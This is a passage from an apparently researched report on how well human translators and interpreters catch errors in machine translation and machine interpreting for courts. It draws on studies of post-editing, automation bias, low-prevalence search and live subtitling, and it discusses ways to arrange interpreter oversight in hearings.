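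Highlights also take up translators' attention. The Leiden translators edited only about half of the highlighted passages, so they looked at many highlights that led to no change. Neither experiment found that highlights made translators faster overall. Three of the eight translators at Leiden felt slower, mainly because they had to examine and delete wrong highlights.

Translators' opinions of these tools are a poor guide to whether they work. Five of the eight at Leiden felt that highlights had made no difference to the errors they found, although the group missed three errors with each kind of highlight and 12 without. Seven of the eight felt that the suggested corrections had helped them detect errors, yet they caught two fewer with suggestions than with highlights alone, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. Most translators in the Italian and Dutch experiment also said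 that highlights had not helped, and some found them distracting. So a court that wants to know whether highlighting helps translators catch more errors will have to plant errors in translations and count how many they catch with and without highlights.

### Errors that the machines made themselves

Planted errors give a clean but artificial measure. Several studies have instead counted how many of the machine's own mistakes people correct. An expert must first find all the mistakes, and most of these studies count minor errors together with serious ones.

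In *QE4PE*, other translators examined a random sample of 148 passages before and after post-editing and graded each error as major or minor. The raw Italian output had 55 major errors, and the versions edited without highlights had 19 on average. In Dutch the number fell from 39 to 24. The net drop across both languages was 54%. Major mistranslations fell by less, from 46 to 28, or 39%. These figures count new errors made by the translators against the ones they corrected, so they are not detection rates. Like the results for planted errors, they suggest that a professional who compares a translation with its original removes many major errors but leaves a good number behind.

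Highlights had no clear benefit in this sample. Italian versions edited with the uncertainty highlights still had 42 major errors, more than twice as many as those edited without help. Among the Dutch versions, those edited with the same highlights had the fewest errors, 18.

The Leiden results look better. Across all four conditions, the average number of major errors per sentence fell from 0.62 to 0.10 in the news texts (a net drop of 84%) and from 0.39 to 0.12 in the biomedical texts (69%). One experienced translator did all the grading. Three of the four conditions included highlights or suggestions, so these figures are weak evidence about unaided work.

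Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as training in translation. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied abstracts of language technology papers that three commercial systems had translated from English into French. Two groups post-edited the translations. One had 16 experts in the field, and the other had only four people, whom the researchers called "translators" although they were drawn from a mix of translators, linguists, students and professors.

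The researchers compared 24 abstracts that both groups had edited. The translators corrected 194 of 358 wrong passages, or 54%, left 131 unchanged, and replaced 33 with another error. The experts corrected 255 of 353, or 72%. The translators also damaged 26 passages that had been right, and the experts damaged 33.

These results are not a good reason for courts to have lawyers, rather than translators, check the output. The researchers encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers, and an author already knows what the text should say. The errors that the experts left were also more often lost or distorted content, while those that the translators left were more often wrong terms. The counts include trivial errors, so 54% is not the rate for serious ones.

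Most of the remaining evidence comes from students, who do somewhat worse than professionals or about the same, depending on the comparison. In *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues gave 20 master's students in Geneva a news article that the translation service DeepL had translated in February 2020. Professors had marked 52 errors in the French version and 42 in the Italian. The students corrected about half, whether the screen showed them the original or the translation first. They had almost no practice in post-editing, and a different professor might have marked a different set of errors.

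The fluent output of newer language models does not seem to have made the task easier for students. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas had 20 undergraduates translate a German news item about inflation into Spanish with ChatGPT and then correct the result. The researchers counted 67 errors in ChatGPT's output. Students corrected 37 of them (55%), left 23 unchanged and replaced seven with different errors. They also introduced 28 new errors into passages that had been correct. The final texts therefore contained 58 errors, only nine fewer than the raw output.

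That result deserves little weight. The text was only 127 words long, and the students' German was closer to intermediate than to the level their course aimed for. Eight of the 20 students have no coded instances, not even a corrected error, and the paper does not establish whether they started with perfect output, did the job flawlessly or barely engaged with it. The 55% is based on the other 12. Many of the errors they left concerned the choice between two Spanish past tenses, which would seldom decide a case.

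An older comparison shows why a detection rate should not stand alone. Yamada, in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, counted only major errors, which makes his study more relevant here than most of the others. In 2014, Japanese students post-edited a text by Google's old statistical system, and in 2017 another group worked on the same text as translated by its neural successor. The newer system made 10 major errors instead of 31, but students corrected a smaller share of them, 68% compared with 77.7%. Since there were fewer to begin with, the finished texts were still better:

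31 × (1 − 0.777) ≈ 6.9 errors left with the old system

10 × (1 − 0.68) = 3.2 errors left with the new one

A better machine can therefore make the final translation safer for the reader even when the reviewer corrects a smaller share of its errors. Individual students corrected between 40% and 90% of errors, so the choice of reviewer mattered more than the choice of system. Yamada took 85% as the professional standard from a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes of English-to-Italian post-editing, which also reported that editors fixed fluency errors more reliably than errors of meaning. That figure covers all types of error in output from older systems, and no professional group in the seeded experiments came near it without highlights.

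### From medical abstracts to court documents

Neither seeded-error experiment included a legal text or recruited sworn or court-certified translators. There does not seem to be a published detection rate for such translators checking machine output, though many policies depend on these translators.

The nearest legal evidence concerns revision rather than post-editing. In *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation*, Prieto Ramos and Guzmán (2024) compared how 44 institutional translators, who work for public bodies, revised a legal text. They scored justified corrections, missed corrections and unnecessary changes. Translators with specialised training in legal translation did better than those with a general translation degree, a law degree or another background. Participants had mixed views on whether the text might be machine output,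 so the study is better evidence about who should check a legal translation than about how many machine errors they would catch.

American guidance uses the word "qualified" without much explanation, and a certificate in general translation may not be enough for an indictment. Legal training would plausibly help with "warrant" and "court order", much as subject knowledge seems to have helped the language-technology experts with their terms. It would less clearly help with a missing "not", a swapped number or a wrong pronoun, which a translator can correct without knowing any law. Catching those errors requires comparing every sentence with the original, and the experiments suggest that experienced people often miss them even with both texts in front of them.

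Until a court measures its own reviewers, it can reasonably assume that a professional translator who checks written machine output without highlights will catch about half to two-thirds of the serious errors. This is a guess based on two small experiments, and a translator who specializes in court documents may well do better.

If the Orange County court's reviewers recognized 62.5% of the Spanish translations that had a major error, the true share with such an error would be 3% / 0.625 = 4.8%, instead of the 3% they reported. If they recognized 44%, it would be 6.8%. Such rates may be acceptable for a video about how to pay a parking fine.

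In a document where any single error could be decisive, such as an asylum statement, the translator needs to catch every consequential error. If a machine translation contains five such errors and the translator has an independent 62.5% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all five is 0.625^5, or about 10%. It rises to 37% at a catch rate of 82%, the estimate for real highlighting, and to 61% at 90.6%. Catches are probably not independent, because careful translators tend to catch more errors than hurried ones. The true chance of catching all five is then somewhat higher than these figures and depends heavily on the translator.

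These rates apply only partly to speech. A translator who checks a written transcript of machine interpreting against its translation is doing much the same job as the people in these experiments. But the experiments started from a correct original, and a transcript of testimony may already be wrong. In Ding's interview, speech recognition caused between 18% and 94% of major errors, depending on the system. Without the recording, a reviewer can catch those errors only if they make the transcript look odd. A reviewer who catches none of them and 62.5% of the rest will find about 51% of all major errors if the share is 18%, and about 4% if it is 94%. With the recording, the reviewer could in principle find the others, but would have to listen to all the testimony as well as read the transcript and the translation, and none of these experiments measured how well anyone does that.

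## Why do reviewers miss errors they are able to recognise?

In the Italian and Dutch experiment, half of the translators who worked without highlights did not correct the removed negation, though all of them surely knew the difference between "did" and "did not". Researchers have proposed several causes. People may trust the machine too readily or stay too close to its wording. Smooth sentences may hide a change of meaning, serious errors may be too rare to keep reviewers alert, and deadlines or low pay may leave too little time. The best experiments on trust and rarity used simulated cockpits and X-ray images, and the evidence from translation is thinner. Reviewers also miss some errors because they do not know the right answer.

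### Trusting a machine that is usually right

In the standard experiment on automation bias, people completed a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that watched the instruments and recommended actions (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better on the monitoring task.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a matching experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching some gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when something needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map never were.

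The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the gauges or the map contradicted the aid's recommendation, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or 65%.

Psychologists call these errors of omission (not acting because the aid gave no alert) and errors of commission (following wrong advice). A post-editor makes something like an error of commission by accepting a wrong sentence with the original in view, and something like an error of omission by skipping a sentence because the software has not highlighted it. The 65% figure does not carry over to translation, because the tasks differ. Reading a gauge takes a glance, while checking a sentence means understanding it in two languages, but a translator does not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

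The students expected the aid to be wrong more often than it was. They estimated that its advice was correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So a warning that the machine makes mistakes, which is what most court disclaimers amount to, may do little to make people check. Because the aid was usually right, it still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. Machine translation could likewise give a court better documents on average while introducing a new kind of error that nobody is looking for.

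Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on automation bias and complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, a condition that fits an interpreter in a busy courtroom better than a translator alone with a document. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Practice does not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also occurs in teams.

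Training may still reduce the bias. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Those who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed wrong advice 2.59 times out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions. But they missed just as many unannounced events. Putting the word "Verify" on the screen made no reliable difference, and neither did adding a second person. Nor did ordering students to verify every recommendation, and most court policies on machine translation rely on an instruction to check.

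Evidence that accountability helps people catch errors is mixed. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers made airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, the pilots did not do significantly better. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. On this evidence, requiring a signature on a translation would not necessarily make the signer check it more closely.

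When explaining their decisions, the same pilots tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. A translator could likewise say, sincerely but wrongly, that she had compared every sentence with the original.

### Starting from the machine's wording

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point, even a poor one. A post-editor sees the machine's sentence before she has thought of her own, and keeping its wording takes less effort than replacing it.

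In *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* (2017), Picinini and Ueffing tried to count the errors this produces. They worked at eBay and used 713 segments of product descriptions, about 15,000 words, which an older Microsoft system had translated from English into Portuguese. One translator post-edited the output, and another language expert then corrected the result to make a reference version.

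An error that survives post-editing may show that the translator accepted the machine's wording, but she may also have skipped the sentence or tried to fix it and failed. To tell these apart, the researchers measured how much each version differed from the next. They used the word error rate:

WER = (words replaced + words deleted + words inserted) / words in the comparison text

| Translator's changes to the machine output | Expert's changes to the translator's version | Likely explanation |
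|---|---|---|
| Almost none, over a run of segments | Many | The translator skipped or rushed the passage |
| Some | Many | The translator accepted the machine's errors |
| Many | Many | The translator lacked the knowledge to correct it |
| Any number | None | No error remained |

A translator may leave a single segment unchanged because the machine got it right. The researchers therefore plotted a rolling average of the amount of editing over 30 segments, and the share of segments in which the translator had changed less than 4% of the words. The editing nearly stopped around segment 441. They read that passage, confirmed that the translator had not edited it properly, and set out to exclude such cases from the count.

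The remaining text had 270 errors that the translator had accepted from the machine, or 18 per thousand words. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a high-quality translation has no more than two errors of any kind per thousand words. The translator had changed 21% of the words in the affected segments, compared with 26% elsewhere, so she was editing these segments but leaving the errors in. "Parent and child" had become "father and son", "neck pain" had become pain in the throat, and "the bar", in a description of a legal publisher's market, read as a place to drink. The first error could affect the outcome of a family court case, and the second an injury claim. Others, such as a missing article at the start of a sentence, would be harmless.

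This is good evidence that a working translator can leave many machine errors in place while editing the words around them. It is weaker evidence of anchoring, because Picinini and Ueffing studied one post-editor and had no comparison group translating from scratch. Some of these errors might have occurred without the machine. For example, a translator who does not know that "the bar" can mean the legal profession would mistranslate it either way.

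Newer tools may add another anchor by suggesting a correction. At Leiden, translators caught slightly fewer errors when they saw suggested wording as well as highlights, as anchoring would predict, but the difference was well within chance. Students may also have left some errors in ChatGPT's German-to-Spanish translation because they relied on it too much, but their weak German would also explain those errors.

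### Smooth sentences with the wrong meaning

Bad grammar can alert a reviewer to a possible translation error. Suppose the original says that a tenant did not sign a lease on Monday. An older system might produce "He the lease not signed the Monday", and any reviewer would go back to the original to repair it. A newer system that gets the sentence wrong might produce "He signed the lease on Monday". That sentence reads normally, so a reviewer who checks the original only when the translation looks odd would miss the error.

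Statistical translation systems, which dominated until about 2016, joined short phrases that they had matched separately, and the joins often showed. A neural system chooses each word based on the whole original sentence and the words it has already produced, so its output reads naturally and is usually more accurate. When it makes an error, however, it tends to produce a natural sentence with the wrong meaning. Speech recognition creates a similar problem. It can transcribe "No lo vi" ("I didn't see it") as "Yo lo vi" ("I saw it"), which is also a correct Spanish sentence.

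Yamada's comparison of two groups of Japanese students gives some support to this explanation. One group edited statistical machine translation in 2014 and the other edited neural machine translation in 2017. The statistical output contained untranslated words, overly literal phrases and grammatical slips, which people find easy to spot. The errors in the neural output were much more like those the students made in their own translations. The 2017 group changed less of the text but found the work about as tiring, rating it at 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, compared with 75% for the 2014 group. Yamada infers that the remaining errors took more thought.

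One sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors the students left. In the English text, Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT Computer. The neural system translated this into natural Japanese that meant he had moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The students changed less of this sentence than of the average sentence, so most of them probably saw nothing wrong.

However, the same sentence was among the two worst in 2014, when students worked from the clumsier output. If smoothness were the main reason for the misses, the older version should have been easier to correct. Yamada attributes the problem largely to the students' English, and in his conclusion he treats the difference between the groups' correction rates as not statistically significant. A cleaner test would show some reviewers a change of meaning in a smooth sentence and others the same change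 in a clumsy one. Without such a test, fluency is a plausible cause of missed errors, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### When serious errors become rare

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a task that resembled airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, researchers usually explain this by saying that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target and stop looking sooner. Similarly, a post-editor who has read fifty correct sentences might start only glancing at the original.

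A serious objection is that people miss far fewer rare targets when they can correct their answers. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among everyday objects and let half of them change their previous answer. Without that option, misses rose from 10% when tools were common to 31% when they were rare. With it, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people had seen the tool but had already pressed "no". Translators can go back to a sentence, so they should be able to repair errors of this kind.

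Radiologists also have time to look properly, yet they too seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment with 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists read these images both scattered over many months through the hospital's normal work, where cancer was rare, and together as a single set. In the normal work they missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the share they missed in the single set. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even among novices, but suggests that its task may have been too easy.

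How often each kind of target appears also matters. Players of a phone game about airport security found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If translators work the same way, correcting a clumsy phrase in every paragraph will not keep them alert to a missing "not" that turns up once a month.

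Rarity and fluency could explain why reviewers catch a smaller share of a better machine's errors but still leave fewer in the final text, as seems to have happened with Yamada's students. Suppose an old machine makes 20 serious errors in a long document. Sixteen are in clumsy sentences, where the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and four are in smooth sentences, where she catches 50%. A new machine makes only the four errors in smooth sentences. Her detection rate falls from 82% to 50%, but the average number of errors she misses also falls, from 3.6 to 2.

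| | Serious errors made | Detection rate | Errors left | Errors left in smooth sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 20 | 82% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| New machine, reviewer equally alert | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| New machine, reviewer less alert | 4 | 40% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the middle row, the detection rate drops from 82% to 50% although the reviewer works exactly as before, simply because the easy errors have gone. In the bottom row, rarity has also made her less alert. The document still has fewer errors than the old machine's, but more of them are in smooth sentences, where a judge has nothing to notice. The new machine leaves fewer errors in total as long as

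n₂(1 − d₂) < n₁(1 − d₁)

where n is the number of errors each machine makes and d is the detection rate. Yamada's students corrected 68% of the new system's major errors. That rate would have had to fall below 31% before they left more errors than with the old system.

Yamada's figures fit the argument but do not test the rarity effect, because major errors were not rare even in his neural output, which had 10 in 486 words. In the two experiments with planted errors, unaided translators caught a larger share at Leiden, where the errors were much denser, as a rarity effect would predict. But the experiments also used different people, texts and errors. The case for a rarity effect in translation therefore rests on analogy with images. A direct test would give two groups of translators the same serious errors, one group in a text full of other errors and the other in a text with hardly any.

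*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in images, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. In translation, a false alarm could waste the reviewer's time or lead them to make a correct sentence wrong.

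### Deadlines, workload and pay

A heavy workload probably makes the problem worse. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do, and Skitka's students were all steering while they watched the gauges. A court translator who also answers the phone and handles urgent requests is closer to that situation than one who can work on a single file without interruption.

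Evidence on deadlines is harder to interpret. Picinini and Ueffing point out that a translator rushing to meet a deadline will leave a visible run of barely edited segments at the end of a file. But the translator they studied left such a run around segment 441 of 713, and they do not report why. A court that keeps both the machine's draft and the final text could look for such runs in its files, though they might also mean that the machine had translated those segments well.

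More time would not prevent every miss. Yamada's students had a week for a take-home assignment that included post-editing a text of under 500 words, and they still left almost a third of the major errors. The Italian and Dutch translators had two weeks. Neither study compared people working under tight and loose deadlines, so time pressure could still cause many additional misses.

Payment by the word gives translators a reason to hurry. In a hypothetical example at five cents a word, a translator who reviews 1,000 words an hour earns $50, while one who compares each sentence carefully and reviews 500 earns $25. The same incentive exists at any flat per-word rate. Translators also earn the same rate for a sentence with a reversed negative as for one with no error.

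In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a visual search experiment, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. A bonus for finding serious errors might therefore help reviewers, but it probably would not cancel out the effect of seeing so few of them. Points in a laboratory game also differ greatly from a translator's income, so they are not a sound basis for predicting how much a change in pay would improve a court's translations.

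### When the reviewer does not know the answer

Not every miss comes from a lapse of attention. One sentence in Yamada's text said that Steve Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of the film *Toy Story*. The machine wrote that he had become a member. Students edited this sentence more than average, and some changed it to say that he had invested money. They had noticed a problem but could not solve it. (Yamada also writes that few students detected the error, which is hard to square with all that editing.)

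Yamada draws on interviews with student translators that showed five ways translators get a meaning wrong. A translator may pay no attention to a phrase because she is careless, or because she learned the wrong meaning long ago and sees no reason to doubt it. If she pays attention, she may find no good solution, rely on a wrong assumption, or understand the phrase but elaborate so much that her translation is wrong.

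A reviewer's long-held misunderstanding is a problem for research on automation bias because, like carelessness, it leaves a wrong phrase unedited. Picinini and Ueffing's method would probably count it as bias if the translator had edited something else in the sentence. Comparing drafts can therefore show which errors a reviewer failed to correct, but often not why.

The highlights in the Italian and Dutch experiment give a rough way to separate inattention from lack of knowledge. One type marked all 13 planted errors, yet the six translators who saw them left 15 of 24 wrong acronyms uncorrected. Inattention alone is unlikely to explain this, because the errors were already highlighted. Many of the translators probably did not know the right acronym or did not think it worth looking up. But this type of highlighting covered so much of the text that some may have stopped taking it seriously.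 Subject knowledge probably also helped the experts who outperformed the translators in the French study, though some of these experts may have been editing their own papers.

Four of the six translators with those same highlights failed to correct the removed negation, but lack of specialist knowledge is a poor explanation for missing a "not". The most likely reason is that they didn't compare that part of the sentence closely with the original, or did so and read what they expected to find.

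A court could learn much more about why a translator missed errors if someone showed her the sentences containing them after the review, next to the original, and asked whether each was correct. If she saw the error at once, she had the knowledge but had not used it. If she still thought the sentence was right, neither better working conditions nor a second reviewer with the same gap in training would have helped.

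## Can an interpreter correct a machine during a live hearing?

An interpreter who monitors a machine in a hearing usually cannot go back to a doubtful sentence, because the witness is already saying something else. We found no experiment in which interpreters corrected machine interpreting live, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from interpreters who work with automatic text on a screen and from a team that corrected live television subtitles. It suggests that an interpreter would catch most errors that look odd but miss many that produce a normal sentence with the wrong meaning.

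### Six seconds of testimony

The monitor has to hear the witness, hear or read the machine's version, compare the two, decide whether any difference matters and, if so, interrupt. Suppose the witness from the earlier example speaks at 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. She says "No lo vi esa noche" ("I did not see him that night") and goes straight on to say, "Llegué a las once y mi hermano ya se había ido" ("I got there at eleven and my brother had already left"). The machine starts each sentence three seconds after she does. The Chinese company ByteDance claims roughly this delay for its own system in an announcement cited by Ding.

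| Time | Witness | Machine's voice | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | "No lo vi esa noche" | Silent | Hears the negative and has to remember it |
| 2–3 s | "Llegué a" | Silent | Follows the new sentence |
| 3–5 s | "las once y mi hermano" | "I saw him that night" | Follows both voices and notices the mismatch |
| 5–6 s | "ya se había" | "I got there" | Decides that it matters and speaks up |

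This monitor needs only a second to decide, but by then the judge has heard the whole false answer. The monitor must also have followed the second sentence, because the machine may get the time or the brother wrong. With a three-second delay, she has to remember seven or eight words of Spanish while she listens to the English. If she takes a few seconds longer to decide, the lawyer may already be asking the next question.

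Captions would spare the interpreter from listening to a second voice, but the system may change a line after she has checked it, as the systems Ding tested did.

A simultaneous interpreter also listens to one language while speaking another, but she chooses how far to stay behind the speaker and knows what she meant by her own words. An interpreter monitoring a machine has to follow the machine's timing and wording. She doesn't have to compose a translation, which may make the work less tiring, but long stretches of correct output could make her listen less closely.

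Post-editors have a much easier task, yet in the experiments with planted errors, those working without highlights corrected only 44% to 62.5% of the serious ones. A live monitor would probably catch fewer. Unlike a post-editor, though, she can hear the witness's tone of voice or see a shake of the head, which could help her catch errors like the lost negative in the example.

### What interpreters do when the screen is wrong

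A court might try to help the monitor with a live transcript. Many interpreters already use software that shows them the speaker's words or picks out numbers and terms. In *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, Defrancq and Fantinuoli gave first-time users a running transcript with the numbers highlighted. The users' accuracy improved for almost every type of number, though they consulted the transcript for only slightly over half of the items. The system was 96% precise, and some evidence suggested that they relied on it too much.

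Other results are also mostly favourable. According to *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (2025), professional interpreters in one experiment made notably fewer errors with a live transcript, but more errors of style. Su and Li's *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting* describes a test by Li and Chmiel in which professionals worked without captions and with captions that were 100%, 95%, 90% or 80% precise. They looked at the captions more than at the speaker, and even the worst captions made them more accurate on names, numbers and key words.

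This is more encouraging for an interpreter than for a monitor. Captions that are right four times out of five can improve an interpreter's average performance even if they mislead her the fifth time, but a monitor is there to catch those errors.

In another experiment on such mismatches, 24 professional conference interpreters heard a speech while reading its text. The researchers had made the two differ on some numbers, names and other words. Under professional standards, interpreters should follow the voice, but these interpreters tended to follow the text, and seeing it made them less accurate on the words that differed.

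If the monitor sees the faulty transcript "Yo lo vi", she can catch the error only by remembering one consonant she heard. A court that wants to give her a transcript should therefore use a different recognition program from the one the machine interpreter uses, although both programs could mishear the same noisy syllable.

An interpreter monitoring a machine translation might also spend less time looking at the translation she is supposed to check than at captions in the speaker's language. Su and Li gave 14 professional interpreters such captions and a machine translation of them, and the interpreters looked more at the captions. But they were interpreting rather than checking, and both texts were about 98% accurate, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have caught errors.

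These aids can also lag behind the speaker. Defrancq's *Virtual Boothmate* reports 2019 tests in which a number took 1.2 seconds on average to appear and a term about three seconds, but the slowest term took 11.3 seconds. A witness speaking at 150 words a minute would say about 28 more words in that time. Newer systems may be faster, but a court would still need to test the monitor's screen with working interpreters. Frittella's *Usability research for interpreter-centred technology* describes such testing for an aid called SmarTerp.

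### How a television team corrected live subtitles

The most useful figures on live correction come from Robert and Remael's *Assessing quality in live interlingual subtitling* (2017), which studied four episodes of a Flemish dance show. A team subtitled an American choreographer's English comments in Dutch. One interpreter spoke a Dutch version into speech recognition software, and a corrector tidied up the resulting text. A second interpreter sat next to the corrector, listened to the English, took notes, compared the English with the Dutch and pointed out what to change. A fourth person put the subtitles on air. The channel delayed the broadcast by one minute to give the team time.

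Robert and Remael distinguished recognition errors, where the software transcribed the Dutch incorrectly, from edition errors, which include omissions, changes of meaning and bad grammar. The first three rows below give the share of the remaining errors that each person corrected, averaged over the four episodes.

| Stage | Recognition errors | Edition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by the first interpreter | 24.6% | 3.2% |
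| Corrected by the corrector, with the second interpreter's help | 91.7% | 31.6% |
| Corrected by the person who put the subtitles on air | 38.9% | 7.4% |
| **Share of all errors that went on air** | **3.0%** | **61.4%** |

Most recognition errors made the Dutch sentence odd, so the corrector could see them without hearing any English. But a subtitle with an omission or a change of meaning often read normally. Only the second interpreter could notice a missing phrase, and rarely did.

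About 70% of the edition errors that went on air were minor, but 39 were omitted clauses and nine gave a wrong meaning that the pictures did not correct. The choreographer spoke about 4,300 words in the four episodes, or roughly 29 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. Viewers therefore received a wrong meaning about once every three minutes of speech, even though the team had two interpreters and a one-minute delay.

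These figures may be too pessimistic for machine interpreting, because the draft came from a person. People tend to omit things, while machines tend to distort them, and a monitor may notice a false statement more easily than a missing one. However, a court could not give its monitor a full minute for each answer.

In *The evaluation and reception of the translation quality of three translation modalities*, Liang and Lu compared raw machine translation for live streams with a human-revised version and with computer-assisted interpreting. They collected the opinions of 80 translation students, so the study cannot show how often reviewers catch errors.

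### Check interpreters and the court record

In long hearings, court interpreters already listen for each other's mistakes. Two usually work as a team, taking turns of about half an hour because tired interpreters make more errors. The one not speaking can look up terms, write down names and figures, and point out slips. Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq report that interpreters get about 40% of numbers wrong in experiments but 18% in the European Parliament, perhaps partly because a colleague in the booth writes the numbers down. The speeches also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the colleague helps.

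A check interpreter usually works for one of the parties, often at a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. When she hears the official interpreter make an error, she typically tells the lawyer who hired her, and the lawyer objects. The official interpreter can accept the correction or defend the original version. If they disagree in court, the judge may hear both interpreters, ask the witness to clarify and decide which version stands. A deposition normally has no judge present, so the disagreement goes into the transcript. An interpreter who notices her own mistake asks to correct the record and gives the right version. The details vary from court to court.

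None of the studies described here measured how many errors check interpreters catch. A court transcript would not provide that number, because it contains the check interpreter's objections but not the errors that both interpreters missed. A check interpreter working for one side also has a reason to keep quiet about errors that help that side.

The same procedure would work less well with a machine. A human interpreter can explain what she heard and why she chose a word, but a machine's output comes with no reliable account of either. The monitor would have to interpret the answer herself. American court transcripts also usually contain only the English. Without an audio recording, the only record of a witness's answer may be "I saw him that night," and a later reviewer couldn't compare it with the original.

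How often the monitor has to interrupt depends on the machine. The American Translators Association, which represents translators and interpreters and so has a stake in the question, reported in June 2025 that the World Health Organization had tested Wordly, a commercial system, 90 times and given it a passing grade only once. Newer systems may do much better. Suppose one makes a consequential error every 500 words. In an hour of continuous speech at 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words, it would make 18 such errors. If the monitor catches half of them and each correction takes 30 seconds, the corrections take four and a half minutes and nine errors remain.

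### Why a late correction may not be enough

Suppose a witness says that she did not see a man that night, but the machine translates her answer as "I saw him that night". The lawyer asks, "How far away was he?" before the interpreter monitoring the machine speaks up. The witness hesitates and asks, "Who?" The court can correct the translation a moment later, but a juror may still think that she was being evasive.

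Errors in translating the lawyer's questions are even harder to undo. If the machine turns "Did you see him that night?" into a Spanish question about the next morning, the witness may truthfully answer the wrong question. Correcting the translation does not answer the original question, so the lawyer has to ask it again, and by then the witness knows that the point matters.

Psychologists call one part of this problem the continued influence effect. In the classic experiments, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet was empty. Many remember the correction but still use the paint and gas to explain the fire.

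The effect may be weaker when a juror hears the correction within seconds, because the juror has had less time to build a story around the error. In such experiments, a correction also tends to work better when it replaces the false explanation with another one. A judge should therefore tell the jury what the witness actually said and that the machine's mistake caused her confusion, instead of only telling them to disregard the earlier sentence.

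### Five ways to arrange the oversight

A court that used machine interpreting against the advice of the National Center for State Courts could have an interpreter monitor it silently, with the power to stop the hearing. This takes little time when the machine is right. Because the interpreter hears the witness, she can catch recognition errors and ask the witness to repeat a word. But people will usually have heard the error before she stops the hearing, and she will miss other errors while her attention is elsewhere. She also needs clear authority to interrupt, because if she has to catch the judge's eye and justify every interruption, she will probably stay silent when she is unsure. She should therefore have a button that cuts off the machine's voice.

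A delay before the output would let the interpreter correct an error before anyone hears it. It would also make questioning very slow, because both the question and the answer must be translated. A one-minute delay on each would add 200 minutes to 100 exchanges. A ten-second delay would add only 33 minutes but leave her little time to compare the versions and type a correction. This design is better suited to one-way speech, such as captions for a party listening to a judge read a long ruling. The dance show suggests that many omissions and changes of meaning would still get through.

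In consecutive mode, the witness stops after each answer, and the court hears the machine's translation only after the interpreter has approved it. Only one person or machine speaks at a time, and the interpreter can replay the recording. That should help her catch lost negatives, wrong numbers and misheard words. She would still approve some errors when she doesn't know the right term or the text on the screen looks convincing.

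In a similar study by Chen and Kruger, as reported by Su and Li, interpreters repeated a speech into recognition software, then interpreted it with the transcript and a machine translation in front of them. They relied more on the machine translation, but paying more attention to it improved quality only when they interpreted into their native language.

A serious practical objection to this design is that an interpreter who has heard and understood the answer could simply interpret it. A 15-word answer takes six seconds to say and about as long to interpret. Checking the machine's version and having a synthetic voice read it out would probably take longer. The court would still need a qualified interpreter in the room, so the machine would not ease the shortage of interpreters. The silent monitor has the same drawback, and she would need breaks as well.

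A court could also have someone repeat the witness's words clearly, in the same language, into a speech recognition program before a machine translates the resulting text. *Testing quality of different live subtitling methods* included this arrangement among five ways of producing Italian subtitles from Spanish speech. This method could prevent many errors caused by noise or an unfamiliar accent, and more people could do the job because the person repeating the words needs to know only one language. But it would not correct translation errors, because nobody would compare the translation with the original.

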